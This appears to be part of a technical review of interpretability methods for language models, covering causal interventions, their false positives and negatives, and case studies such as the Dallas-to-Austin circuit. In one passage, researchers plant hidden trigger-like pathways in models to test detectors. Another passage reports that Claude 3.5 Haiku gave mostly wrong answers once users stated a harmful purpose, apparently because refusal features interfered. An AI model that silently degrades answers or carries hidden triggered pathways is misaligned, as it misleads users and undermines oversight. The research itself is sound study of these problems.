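An intervention can produce a false negative, in which removing a component has little effect although the model uses it. It can also produce a false positive, in which the output changes as predicted but through a route that the model doesn't normally use.

### When other components compensate

Many false negatives come from self-repair, in which other components make up for the one that researchers removed. In GPT-2 Small, eight backup heads take over when the name mover heads are removed. McGrath and colleagues saw later layers compensate for the loss of a whole layer, and called this the Hydra effect. Suppose a main head adds 2 to the logit difference, and its backup adds nothing while the main head is working but 1.8 once it is removed. Removing the main head then lowers the logit difference by only 0.2, even though the head normally contributes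 2.

| Intervention | Logit difference | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | – |
| Remove the main head | 1.8 | −0.2 |
| Remove the backup | 2 | 0 |
| Remove both | 0 | −2 |
| Remove the main head and hold the backup at its original output | 0 | −2 |

Removing both heads reveals the redundancy, and holding the backup fixed also shows which of them does the work in an ordinary run.

The distortion can be large enough to reverse a ranking. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) patched heads in GPT-2 Small and measured an effect of 0.14 for the name movers and 0.74 for the backups, so the backups looked about five times as important. When they averaged over many choices of which other heads to hold fixed, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

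Researchers usually don't know in advance which heads back each other up, and GPT-2 Small's heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. JuntaLearner, the method in *Slaying the Hydra*, therefore learns which groups are worth testing. It gives every head an adjustable chance of selection, draws several groups, and patches all the heads in each group together. It then adjusts the chances to favour groups whose removal does the most damage. The groups shrink during training, typically from 20 heads to one in GPT-2 Small. Large groups can include both a head and its backups, while smaller groups help show which of those heads are important. The method can also hold some later heads at their original outputs.

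Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this on five tasks in each of three models. They scored each method by how much damage removing its top-ranked heads did, with extra weight on small circuits and a maximum score of 1. JuntaLearner averaged 0.65, ordinary patching of one head at a time 0.64, and edge attribution patching 0.56. Choosing the best settings for each task raised JuntaLearner's average to 0.67, but the researchers chose those settings using the same scores they report. Holding later heads fixed during training lowered every score on GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.1 8B. So although self-repair badly distorts some rankings, correcting for it made little difference on average. JuntaLearner's clearer advantage over ordinary patching was speed on the largest model, where training took about 15 minutes on the slowest task and patching took 97.

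Holding a backup fixed also puts the network in a state that no natural input would produce, because the main head is gone but the backup behaves as if it were still there. Many false positives arise from states like this.

### Swapping along a misleading direction

A swap can change the output even if it combines two directions that play no part in how the model normally computes its answer. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain this with two activations. The first is 1 for one value of a concept and −1 for the other, but no later component reads it. Later components read the second, but it is zero on every natural input. The model passes the concept on by some other route.

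Suppose the source input gives (1, 0) and the base input gives (−1, 0). A swap along the diagonal direction v = (0.71, 0.71) replaces the base's value along v, which is −0.71, with the source's, which is 0.71. The difference is 1.41, so the swap adds 1.41 · v, or (1, 1), to the base:

| Swap | New activation | What later components read |
|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| First activation only | (1, 0) | 0 |
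| Second activation only | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Along the diagonal | (0, 1) | 1 |

The diagonal carries the concept from the first activation into the second. The output then changes as if the model had used the concept here, although natural inputs never affect the output through this route.

A misleading intervention can produce the same output as a correct one. Makelov and colleagues built a small network that copies its input x to the output. Its three hidden units hold (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, swapping in the source's value for the third unit changes the output to 5, as it should. But swapping in the source's component along the diagonal of the first two units changes the hidden values to (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 · 2 + 1 = 5.

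DAS, which learns the direction to swap, can find such directions because its training rewards only the right output. The researchers used it to look for a direction that encodes the position of the repeated name in GPT-2 Small. They searched in two places between the heads that send this signal and the name movers that receive it: an MLP block that earlier work had found to contribute little, and the residual stream just after it.

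| What they swapped | Fall in the logit difference, MLP neurons | Fall in the logit difference, residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its unread part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

A fall of more than 100 per cent means the model came to prefer the wrong name on average. The unread part of the MLP block's activation is the part that has no effect on the output of the block's output matrix. Every part of the residual stream can affect some later component, so its unread part is defined as the part that has no effect on the name movers' queries.

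The direction in the residual stream passes both checks. The MLP block's direction loses most of its effect when its unread part is removed, and swapping the block's entire activation slightly strengthens the original answer. When the researchers gave the block random weights, DAS found a direction with an even larger effect, so the result seems to depend on the block's position rather than on anything it learned.

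Makelov and colleagues therefore expect such directions in most MLP blocks that lie between two communicating components. The block's neurons pick up the concept from the residual stream, and its output matrix can write to the direction that later components read. In GPT-2 Small, this matrix maps 3,072 neurons to 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in the neurons' activation space have no effect on its output. They found the same pattern in GPT-2 XL's recall of facts. This would explain why researchers can make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome by editing weights even in layers that don't seem to store the tower's location. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence about where a model stores a fact.

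### Is it really an illusion?

Two months later, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), a group that includes the developers of DAS, rejected this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They showed that a genuine direction can also fail the check for unread parts. In the copying network, everyone agrees that the third unit is the real route. But raising that unit by 2 while lowering the second by 1 leaves the output unchanged, so most of the third unit's direction counts as unread. With that part removed, swapping 5 into a run on 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5.

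They agree that the geometry is common but call it a fact about how networks represent things, not an illusion. They also consider the evidence from real models weak. Swapping the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. The logit difference can exaggerate such effects, since lowering the right answer's probability from 50.5 to 50.25 per cent would roughly halve it. In the experiment on facts, each direction was trained and tested on a single pair, so DAS only had to learn to return the source's answer.

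The objection about facts is convincing, but the one about accuracy is less so. Several heads send the position signal, so a component can contribute to the answer without being able to change it alone. The result for the whole activation is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the MLP block passes on the position. Makelov and colleagues concede that the block could contain two useful signals that cancel out, but think it unlikely that this would happen in block after block. Whether or not "illusion" is the right word, the direction can influence the answer, but that alone doesn't show that the model uses the direction.

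### Off-distribution activations

The swap from (−1, 0) to (0, 1) is an extreme case of a common problem. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, examined one example each of difference-of-means patching, sparse autoencoder reconstruction and DAS. In all three, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than the natural ones were from each other. This suggests that the problem is widespread, but it doesn't show how often the problem invalidates a result.

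Even values taken from real inputs can combine into an unnatural state. Suppose all natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1. Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that swapping single entries between activations eventually produces one outside the natural region, unless that region is a box aligned with the axes.

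Leaving the region is harmless if later layers ignore the change, or if they use only the sign of a number and the sign stays the same. It is harmful to a claim about the model's own mechanism if it activates something that natural inputs don't. Grant and colleagues show that this can happen even when researchers simply add a difference of means. In their example, a network has these natural activations:

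- class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0)
- class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1)

The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). One unit in the next layer computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄), which is zero for all four activations. Adding the difference to the first class B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which raises the unit's value to 0.5. The network now outputs "A", but only because of this unit, while the two units that normally detect class A stay at zero. Adding the same vector to the other class B activation also produces "A", but through one of the normal units, so the outputs alone wouldn't show which kind of unit was responsible.

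An intervention can also have side effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the example, the edited activation still gives "A" in most contexts, but a context signal normally too weak to matter changes the answer to a third class. A researcher who never tried such a context would think the edit had no side effects.

### Planting hidden pathways

Methods for detecting interventions that succeed for the wrong reason are hard to test, because nobody knows which interventions in an ordinary language model do so. Liu and Chen created known cases by planting hidden pathways in GPT-2 Small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. A planted unit becomes active only if the activation goes further in some direction than on any benchmark prompt, so planting it doesn't change the model's behaviour on those prompts. Switching the pathways off after a successful intervention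 shows whether the success depended on them.

The benchmark covers 928 configurations and 1,405,500 interventions on two tasks, subject–verb agreement and the choice between "he" and "she". Liu and Chen found that two common measures of distance from natural activations did not reliably separate successes through a planted pathway from genuine ones. On the gender task, the success through a planted pathway started from the more distant activations only 21 to 46 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the type of pathway. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so distance was misleading on this task. The figure never rose above 62 per cent on either task. A likely reason is that a small change can trigger a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one.

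Looking at later layers worked better. The researchers reran each intervention while clamping the later MLP neurons to their ranges in natural runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. In 82 to 100 per cent of cases, this test correctly identified the successful intervention that used a planted pathway, provided the pathway pushed individual neurons outside their natural ranges.

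DAS used these detectable pathways heavily. When the researchers trained it on models that contained them, the pathways supplied most of the margin in 81 to 100 per cent of its successes on the gender task. On subject–verb agreement, where the models' own signal is stronger, they did so in at most 7 per cent of successes in GPT-2 Small but 47 to 76 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers deliberately made the pathways easy to exploit, so these figures show how DAS behaves when a shortcut exists and don't measure how often real models contain one.

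In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successes with standard interventions showed this kind of reliance. Liu and Chen then barred DAS from using the direction it would normally find and the direction in which activations vary most. DAS still succeeded 2,232 times in Pythia-6.9B, and none of these successes failed the clamping test. The model's own signal probably extends over several directions, so DAS could find it in those that remained.

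The same restriction produced a different result in Qwen2.5-7B, where 49 of 154 successes on subject–verb agreement depended on neurons outside their natural ranges. All 49 came from interventions at the last token. They are only candidates for false positives, because the model has no planted pathways to switch off and self-repair in later layers can also distort the clamping test.

### Maps that can match any algorithm

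DAS normally looks for a rotation of the activations, which assumes that the network stores each variable along straight directions. Some features may not be stored that way, so a more flexible map might seem like an improvement. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any reversible function, it can match any network to any algorithm under five assumptions:

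1. The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
2. Different inputs always give different activations at every layer.
3. Every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

For example, suppose the algorithm's only intermediate step is to determine which of two names comes first. Because every input has its own activation, a sufficiently flexible map can identify the input and label it with the right order, even if the network never computed that order. After a swap, the map can convert the new label into any activation that makes the network give the answer the algorithm requires. The network then gives that answer even though the map, rather than the network, carried out the algorithm.

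The proof shows that such a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data. Sutter and colleagues also trained non-linear maps on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. On the task with the repeated name, the maps predicted the result of held-out swaps perfectly, even when the models had random weights and couldn't do the task. Hewitt and Liang showed that flexible probes have the same weakness by training them to predict labels assigned to words at random.

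More flexible maps can also hide real findings. In a small network that compares two pairs of objects, linear maps worked well in early layers and much worse in the third, which suggested where the network held the intermediate results. Non-linear maps worked almost perfectly in all three layers, so they didn't reveal this difference.

Restricting the search to linear maps avoids the trivial result but could miss variables that the network stores in another form. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose the right amount of flexibility. However, simpler maps became more accurate as the 410-million-parameter model trained, and linear ones came close to perfect only at the end. Comparing several maps on trained and untrained versions of a network is therefore more informative than relying on a single high score.

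### Controls and the case they miss

Each of these errors suggests a control:

| Possible error | Control | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| A backup hides a component's role | Remove likely backups too, or hold them fixed | The effect becomes much larger |
| A swap uses a route that is normally silent | Swap the whole component, and repeat the search in the residual stream | Swapping the whole component does nothing |
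| DAS has memorised its examples | Test on new names, facts and sentence templates | Accuracy falls sharply |
| The map does the computation itself | Run the same search on a network with random weights | Accuracy is about as high |
| The edit pushes later neurons outside their natural ranges | Clamp those neurons to their natural ranges | The predicted answer disappears |

Researchers can also try to prevent the problem during training. Grant and colleagues penalised DAS for producing activations far from natural ones with the intended values, which reduced the distance in a 7-billion-parameter language model without lowering accuracy. But distance at the point of intervention poorly predicts the route an intervention takes, so Liu and Chen penalised unusual activity in later layers instead. On GPT-2 Small's gender task, this cut the share of DAS successes that relied mainly on detectable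 planted pathways from almost 100 per cent to under 5 per cent, while the success rate fell only from 94–98 to 87–89 per cent. The penalty helped much less when they barred DAS from the model's main directions for gender, and at least 92 per cent of the remaining successes still relied on the planted pathways.

Even the clamping test often misses another type of planted pathway, which spreads its signal over 128 existing neurons and keeps each one within its natural range, so that only the combination of values is unusual. In the three larger models, clamping picked out the success that used such a pathway only 39 to 70 per cent of the time. Comparing whole patterns of activity with those in similar natural runs raised this rate to 73 to 85 per cent in most settings, but it stayed at 48 per cent for the gender task in Qwen2.5-7B.

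This greatly limits what the results for unmodified models can show. The threshold Liu and Chen used for those models would catch 80 to 94 per cent of the successes that depend on detectable pathways, but at most 2.6 per cent of those that depend on unusual combinations of neurons. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the last token. Interventions in GPT-2 or Pythia could therefore work through unusual combinations of neurons, or through attention heads, without the test detecting it.

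## What do the four steps look like on one behaviour?

A weakness in one step is easier to judge when you can see how its results were used in the other steps. Three studies each took one behaviour through all four steps. The behaviours were a model's answer to a geography question, a model's wrong answers to users who state a harmful purpose, and a classifier's reliance on gender.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

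Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. Both methods would give the same answer, so Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the model's computation in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

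For this short prompt, the researchers needed to record only the vectors going into and out of every MLP block, the attention weights and the scaling factors. Ameisen and colleagues report that training the dictionary took far more recording, with activations from about 16 billion tokens.

The dictionary was a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million latents, about 235 of them active on an average token. The researchers labelled latents by reading passages that activated them and checking which words they promoted. Several latents each responded to a specific aspect of Texas, such as the state's law and government, and the researchers combined these into the group that appears as the "Texas" step in the published account. Another latent was active on landmarks in central Texas, but they put it in a "say Austin" group because "Austin" was the word it promoted most.

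The transcoder's reconstructions of Haiku's MLP outputs already had a normalised error of 21.7 per cent. The error was about 11.5 per cent for the 18-layer model, whose replacement predicted the same next token as the original half the time. Haiku's replacement may well match less often, although errors in two different models aren't strictly comparable.

Ameisen and colleagues also measure what share of the influence on an output comes from the words of the prompt rather than from error nodes. For the 18-layer model's completion of "Examiner interviews are available via", that share was 61 per cent.

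The Dallas graph contains these routes:

- The Dallas latents activate the Texas group, with some help from latents for "state".
- The latents for "capital" activate a "say a capital" group.
- The Texas and "say a capital" groups raise the score for "Austin", both directly and through the "say Austin" group.
- The Dallas latents also activate the "say Austin" group directly, without going through Texas.

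The last route is the kind of shortcut you would expect from memorisation, so the graph supports both explanations to some degree. It can't show why the attention heads fetched information about Dallas, because its attention weights are frozen. The published version is also much simpler than the original. The researchers tagged some nodes of interest so that the software would keep them, then pruned the graph again.

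Since the graph describes the replacement model, they tested its predictions in Haiku itself. They settled their labels and groups before measuring any effects, which kept them from adjusting the groups to fit the results. They then set one group at a time to −2 times its normal activation. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives these results:

| Group set to −2 times its activation | Most likely next word |
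|---|---|
| None | "Austin" (98%) |
| Dallas | "Albany" (34%), just ahead of "Sacramento" (33%) |
| Texas | No clear favourite, and "Austin" falls to 6% |
| Say a capital | "Texas" (76%) |
| State | "Austin" (91%) |

As the graph predicts, the model named the capital of the wrong state when the researchers suppressed the Dallas group, and named the right state instead of its capital when they suppressed "say a capital".

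For the main test, they ran similar prompts about other places, such as "the state containing Oakland", and found the group that corresponded to Texas in each. They suppressed Texas in the Dallas prompt and activated the other group in its place:

| Replacement for Texas | Strength | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| California | 2× | "Sacramento" (97%) |
| Georgia | 2× | "Atlanta" (78%) |
| British Columbia | 8× | "Victoria" (92%) |
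| China | 8× | "Beijing" (66%) |
| Byzantine Empire | 8× | "Constantinople" (93%) |

This is strong evidence that later layers can use the place represented at this point in the computation to produce its capital. A memorised link between Dallas and Austin couldn't explain these answers. The places that aren't US states needed four times the strength, and Lindsey and colleagues suggest that these places fit less naturally into the mechanism. At that strength, the activations may also be far from those the model produces on its own.

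The tests provide much less evidence about the shortcut. In an invented example, the Texas group adds 3 to the logit for "Austin" and the shortcut adds 2. Setting the Texas group to zero would leave 2, which would reveal the shortcut. Setting it to −2 times its activation would make it subtract 6, for a total of −4, and "Austin" would disappear even though the shortcut still adds 2. Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of intervention strengths somewhat ad hoc. They often need negative multiples to change the output, probably because their interventions capture the mechanism only partly. They also typically try several layers and report the one with the largest effect.

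The method fixes the MLP outputs up to a chosen layer, so latents before that layer have to respond as the graph's direct connections predict. Only the effects in later layers and in the output test the graph. On 20 prompts, the influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first latent. But when the researchers disturbed the replacement model and the original 18-layer model in the same way, the results diverged more with each further layer. A short chain such as Dallas–Texas–Austin therefore deserves more trust than a long one.

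Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It usually failed on prompts of more than about a hundred tokens, long chains of reasoning, obscure names, and questions about why a model didn't do something. They present the published cases as successes that show a mechanism exists, and make no claim about how common it is.

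Some evidence suggests that the Texas step is typical of such questions. Patel and colleagues almost always found the unstated state or country when they used automated annotation on graphs from Gemma 2 2B. Several groups have re-implemented attribution graphs for open models, as Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report, so people outside Anthropic can examine similar cases.

### Wrong answers under harm pressure

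These graphs explain some prompts badly, including multiple-choice questions. When Haiku was asked what year World War II ended and answered "(B) 1945", the graph traced the answer to a latent for tokens that follow "(b)". It didn't show how the model selected 1945 as the right year, because the model did that through its attention weights.

A study in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (November 2025) tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on 129 questions with two possible answers, with and without a statement suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer. The model got every question right without the statement and 48.1 per cent right with it. Guessing would give about 50 per cent, so the accuracy alone doesn't show whether the model was withholding answers or had become confused about them.

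To isolate features, the researchers took latents from an existing crosscoder. One is normally active on the correct option in a multiple-choice question, and another is active when the model needs to give an answer. In some attention heads, the second latent supplies the query and the first supplies the matching key, so these heads copy the correct option's letter forward.

The researchers considered three explanations for the wrong answers:

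| Explanation | What it predicts | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| The model comes to treat the wrong answer as true | The "correct answer" latent is more active on the wrong option | True in only 7% of cases |
| The heads select the right answer, and a later layer reverses it | The heads still attend more to the right option | They often attended more to the wrong one |
| Refusal interferes with the heads | Refusal latents reduce attention to the right option | Supported by the tests below |

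The first elimination depends on the latent's label being accurate. If the latent actually detects something that usually goes with correct answers, such as familiar wording, it could stay active on the right option whatever the model treats as true. The second elimination is more reliable because it depends only on the heads' attention.

To test the third explanation, the researchers split each attention score into contributions from pairs of latents. The score is a dot product, so if the query and the key are both sums of latents' directions, the score is a sum with one term for each pair. A "refuse and redirect" latent on the query side had strong negative terms with "harm detection" latents on the key side. In ordinary text, the refusal latent is active when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative.

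A small example shows how this could make the model choose the wrong option. Suppose the normal mechanism adds 3 to the score of the right option and nothing to the wrong one. With a harmful statement, the right option looks more dangerous, so the refusal term subtracts 4 from its score and only 0.5 from the other. The scores in this table are invented, but the accuracies are real:

| Condition | Score of right option | Score of wrong option | Attention to right option | Haiku's accuracy |
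|---|---|---|---|---|
| No harmful statement | 3 | 0 | 95% | 100% |
| Harmful statement | −1 | −0.5 | 38% | 48.1% |
| Refusal latent suppressed | 3 | 0 | 95% | 93% |
| Harm detection raised on wrong option | −1 | −4 | 95% | 81% |
| Harm detection suppressed on right option | 3 | −0.5 | 97% | No consistent recovery |

The third row shows the main result: negative steering on a single latent undid almost all of the damage. Steering a refusal latent might restore accuracy in several ways, such as by making the model more compliant in general. The researchers therefore repeated the test on the query side alone, in a subset of heads in the middle layers, and got the same result, which restricts the effect to the route they had proposed. Attention to the right option also recovered.

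They ruled out another explanation, that the refusal latent acts directly against the "correct answer" latent. They measured the interactions of 1,000 random pairs of latents in one of these heads. The interaction between refusal and harm detection was 3.4 standard deviations below the average, while the interaction between refusal and the correct answer was negligible. Some pairs in a large dictionary would probably be that far from the average by chance, so the steering results are better evidence.

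The last row of the table doesn't fit the simple account, under which suppressing harm detection on the right option should work at least as well as suppressing refusal. Anthropic suggests that the model may assess harm over many layers and with several latents, so that suppressing one isn't enough. The crosscoder's unexplained error also interacts with the refusal latent in ways the researchers haven't fully described. It would help to know whether the 7 per cent of questions that steering failed to correct are the same 7 per cent on which the "correct answer" latent favoured the wrong option.

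The study doesn't establish how the behaviour arose. Before it was trained to be an assistant, the base model got every question right, even with the harmful statements. The later training could have created the mechanism or extended one that already existed. The researchers found similar interactions when users listed medical symptoms or asked for a fake invoice, but they ask readers to treat all of these results as preliminary.

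### Removing gender from a classifier

In an earlier study, *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used interpretation to repair a model. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women. The classifier could therefore score perfectly by detecting gender, and nothing in the data would reveal the mistake.

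On a balanced set, with equal numbers of men and women in each profession, the classifier identified the profession correctly only 61.9 per cent of the time. Its answers matched the person's gender 87.4 per cent of the time. The usual remedies need some labelled examples in which gender and profession come apart. Marks and colleagues assumed that nobody had any, and developed a method called SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming):

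1. Record activations while the classifier reads the original, unbalanced biographies.
2. Split them into latents with sparse autoencoders trained on every layer's attention output, MLP output and residual stream.
3. Estimate how much setting each latent to zero would affect the classifier's accuracy, using integrated gradients, and keep the latents with large effects.
4. Have a person inspect each remaining latent and switch off those that are irrelevant to the task.

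The third step left 67 latents. For each one, the researchers looked at the passages that activated it most and the words whose probabilities changed most when it was switched off. They judged 55 irrelevant, including some that promoted female-associated language in biographies of women. After switching off all 55, they could also retrain the classifier on the same unbalanced data.

| Method | Matches profession | Matches gender | Accuracy for the worst group |
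|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 latents chosen with balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

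The worst group is the one the classifier got wrong most often out of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. Concept bottleneck probing, a competing method, gives the classifier only a measure of how similar an activation is to each concept on a chosen list. SHIFT outperformed it on every measure, and with retraining came close to a classifier trained on balanced data.

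The row for latents chosen with balanced data is a check on the person's judgement. For that row, the software removed the 55 latents in the circuit that contributed most to detecting gender. Measuring that contribution requires labels that SHIFT doesn't use. The person's choices worked equally well for profession and better for the worst group.

The comparison with neurons is less convincing than it looks. Marks and colleagues abandoned a neuron-based version of SHIFT because they could interpret almost none of the neurons. But they count any single entry of an activation vector as a neuron, including the entries of an MLP block's output. Arora and colleagues later found that using those output entries gives much larger circuits than using the block's own neurons.

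The autoencoders also failed to capture 1 to 15 per cent of the variance in the activations. Error nodes represent this missing part in the circuit, and a person can't judge whether they carry information about gender. In circuits the researchers built for subject–verb agreement in the same model, removing the residual stream's error nodes severely disrupted performance. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated the circuit analysis of the professions classifier with two other autoencoders, one fine-tuned for the purpose, and both circuits still included error nodes that affected the result.

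The agreement circuits also show that keeping an explanation readable can make it less faithful. Fewer than 100 nodes could account for most of the model's performance. But for a case study of sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", Marks and colleagues set a high threshold to keep manual labelling practical. The resulting circuit had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21, meaning it recovered about a fifth of the performance lost when every node is replaced by its average.

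### How the three studies compare

| Study | Step that carried the conclusion | Weakest step |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | Testing causes, because swapping the state changed the capital | Finding patterns, because the graph takes attention as given and depends on groups made by hand |
| Harm pressure | Finding patterns, because the attention heads' behaviour separated the rival explanations | Isolating features, because the claim about what the model knows depends on one latent's label |
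| Gender | Isolating features, because a person could tell which latents to remove | Finding patterns, because the repair used a list of latents and ignored the connections between them |

The Dallas study needed the most human judgement. The researchers chose the prompt, grouped the latents, tagged nodes to keep, and decided where and how strongly to intervene. In the harm-pressure study, the researchers had to think of the rival explanations and find latents that could distinguish them, so any explanation they missed would have gone untested. SHIFT needed 67 decisions about whether a latent was relevant.

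Those 67 decisions are also the easiest to check, because the balanced biographies show whether they worked as a whole, whatever the individual latents represent. But this tests the repair rather than the labels, since removing a mislabelled latent could still have been the right decision. The two studies of Haiku make claims about how the model reaches an answer, which a list of correct answers can't confirm. Those claims depend more heavily on the labels and on the choice of interventions.

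## Would a second analyst reach the same explanation?

Each of these three case studies came from a single team, which chose its own prompts, latents, measures and thresholds. Another team could make different but equally reasonable choices, and its explanation might contradict the first. It may be impossible to work out which is right, because incompatible explanations can pass the same tests.

### Many perfect explanations of one tiny network

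Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call this problem non-identifiability. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data could in principle single out one value for it. The researchers looked for the same property in explanations of networks small enough for a computer to check huge numbers of candidates. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There is more than one way to build XOR from simpler steps:

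| Inputs A, B | A or B | A and B | A but not B | B but not A | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A network could work out whether exactly one of A and B is true in two ways. It could check that "A or B" is true and "A and B" is false, or it could check whether either "A but not B" or "B but not A" is true. Both give the same answers but different intermediate results, so one would expect the activations to show which method the network uses.

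The researchers first searched for circuits by running every possible sub-network on its own, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then interpreted these circuits by labelling each neuron with a logic gate, accepting any gate whose 0s and 1s matched separate ranges of the neuron's activation. Suppose a neuron adds the two inputs, so that its activation is 0, 1, 1 and 2 for the four possible input pairs. It is an "or" gate if we count every activation above 0.5 as a 1, but an "and" gate if we count only those above 1.5. On average, about 536 complete sets of labels fitted each circuit, which gives 45,543 explanations in total.

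They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for activations that could hold its intermediate results. They counted 56 formulas for XOR that a network of this depth could implement, and tested two. A match had to pass every interchange intervention, a test that swaps an intermediate result between inputs. Both formulas matched the network, in 159 different ways in total.

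Some of these numbers reflect lenient tests. A sub-network counted as a perfect circuit if its outputs were right, and XOR has only four input combinations, so a test of completeness would probably reject many of the 85. But interchange interventions, which are among the strictest tests in common use, didn't narrow the candidates to one explanation either, even when simpler explanations were preferred.

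Spare capacity seems to make the problem worse. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. The number fell when a network of fixed size had to compute more gates at once, up to four. Language models are very large but also perform many tasks, so we can't tell from these results whether the problem is better or worse in them. The problem did persist in a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, whose last few layers alone contained 3,209 perfect circuits.

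An explanation can be useful without being unique. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics and get the same predictions. This argument is a good defence of a repair, such as removing gender from the professions classifier, but it is less satisfying to someone who wants to know how a model actually reached a decision.

### Running one analysis 15,840 ways

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document the systems' general logic. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, August 2026) tested whether two competent analysts would file compatible accounts of a system's logic if both based them on circuits. It used multiverse analysis, a method from psychology in which a researcher runs every defensible combination of analysis choices and reports how much the conclusion varies.

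Mahale used GPT-2 Small and the indirect object task, and varied seven choices:

- how to score the connections
- how to ablate them
- which corrupted prompts to use
- how to measure a circuit's success
- where to set the threshold that determines its size
- how to word the prompts
- which random sample of prompts to draw

Every option came from a published implementation. Before the main run, Mahale registered the analysis plan and wrote an abstract for each possible outcome. Only 15,840 of the 18,480 planned combinations ran, because one scoring method crashed every time. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of those, which left 7,561 combinations.

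A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement about where it mostly lies (early, middle or late layers) and how large it is (sparse, moderate or distributed). Two settings chosen at random produced different statements 73.2 per cent of the time. The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1 per cent of settings, and the next, "late layers, sparse", from 28.5 per cent. The median pair of circuits shared only 4 per cent of the connections found in either. Standardising the measure of success helped more than standardising any other choice, but 59.4 per cent of pairs still produced different statements.

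Much of this disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. All the circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections led to the "early, distributed" statement, while the "late, sparse" statements came from small circuits. The two statements could describe parts of one mechanism. For example, a small circuit might include only the name movers near the output and leave out the earlier heads that detect the repeated name. When Mahale removed size from the statement and compared only circuits of equal size, disagreement fell to 27.1 per cent.

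Random circuits of equal size disagreed more often, 38.2 per cent of the time, so the search finds something beyond chance. At 500 to 2,000 connections, random circuits disagreed less often than the ones the search found, but only because random circuits that large touch nearly every component and so nearly always lead to the same statement.

Even 27.1 per cent is a lot of disagreement over whether a mechanism is mainly in the early, middle or late layers. But the figure comes from one small model and one task. Mahale has registered a plan to repeat the test on Pythia-160M, and thinks larger models could change the result in either direction.

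### Can different circuits do the same job?

Two analysts who select different connections may still have found the same mechanism. Makou, Niu and colleagues argued this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (June 2026), using a copying task. A model reads five random words, a sixth word, ten other words, and then the first five again, and must then produce the sixth. They used ACDC to find circuits in five Pythia models. The words came from one of four frequency bands, from less common to very common, or from a mixture. Three runs for each model and word set gave 75 circuits.

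In the largest model, circuits for two different word-frequency bands had an average overlap of 0.37, where 1 means identical and 0 means no shared connections. Two runs on the same band had an overlap of only 0.39, so most of the difference between the bands' circuits had nothing to do with word frequency. Very few of the connections that appeared in only one band's circuits recurred from run to run.

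The researchers then added the connections found for just one band to those shared by every band's circuits. The gain in accuracy on the other bands was 81 to 97 per cent of the gain on that band, depending on the model. The connections shared by most bands alone recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. The researchers conclude that the search selects somewhat arbitrarily among connections that can do the same job.

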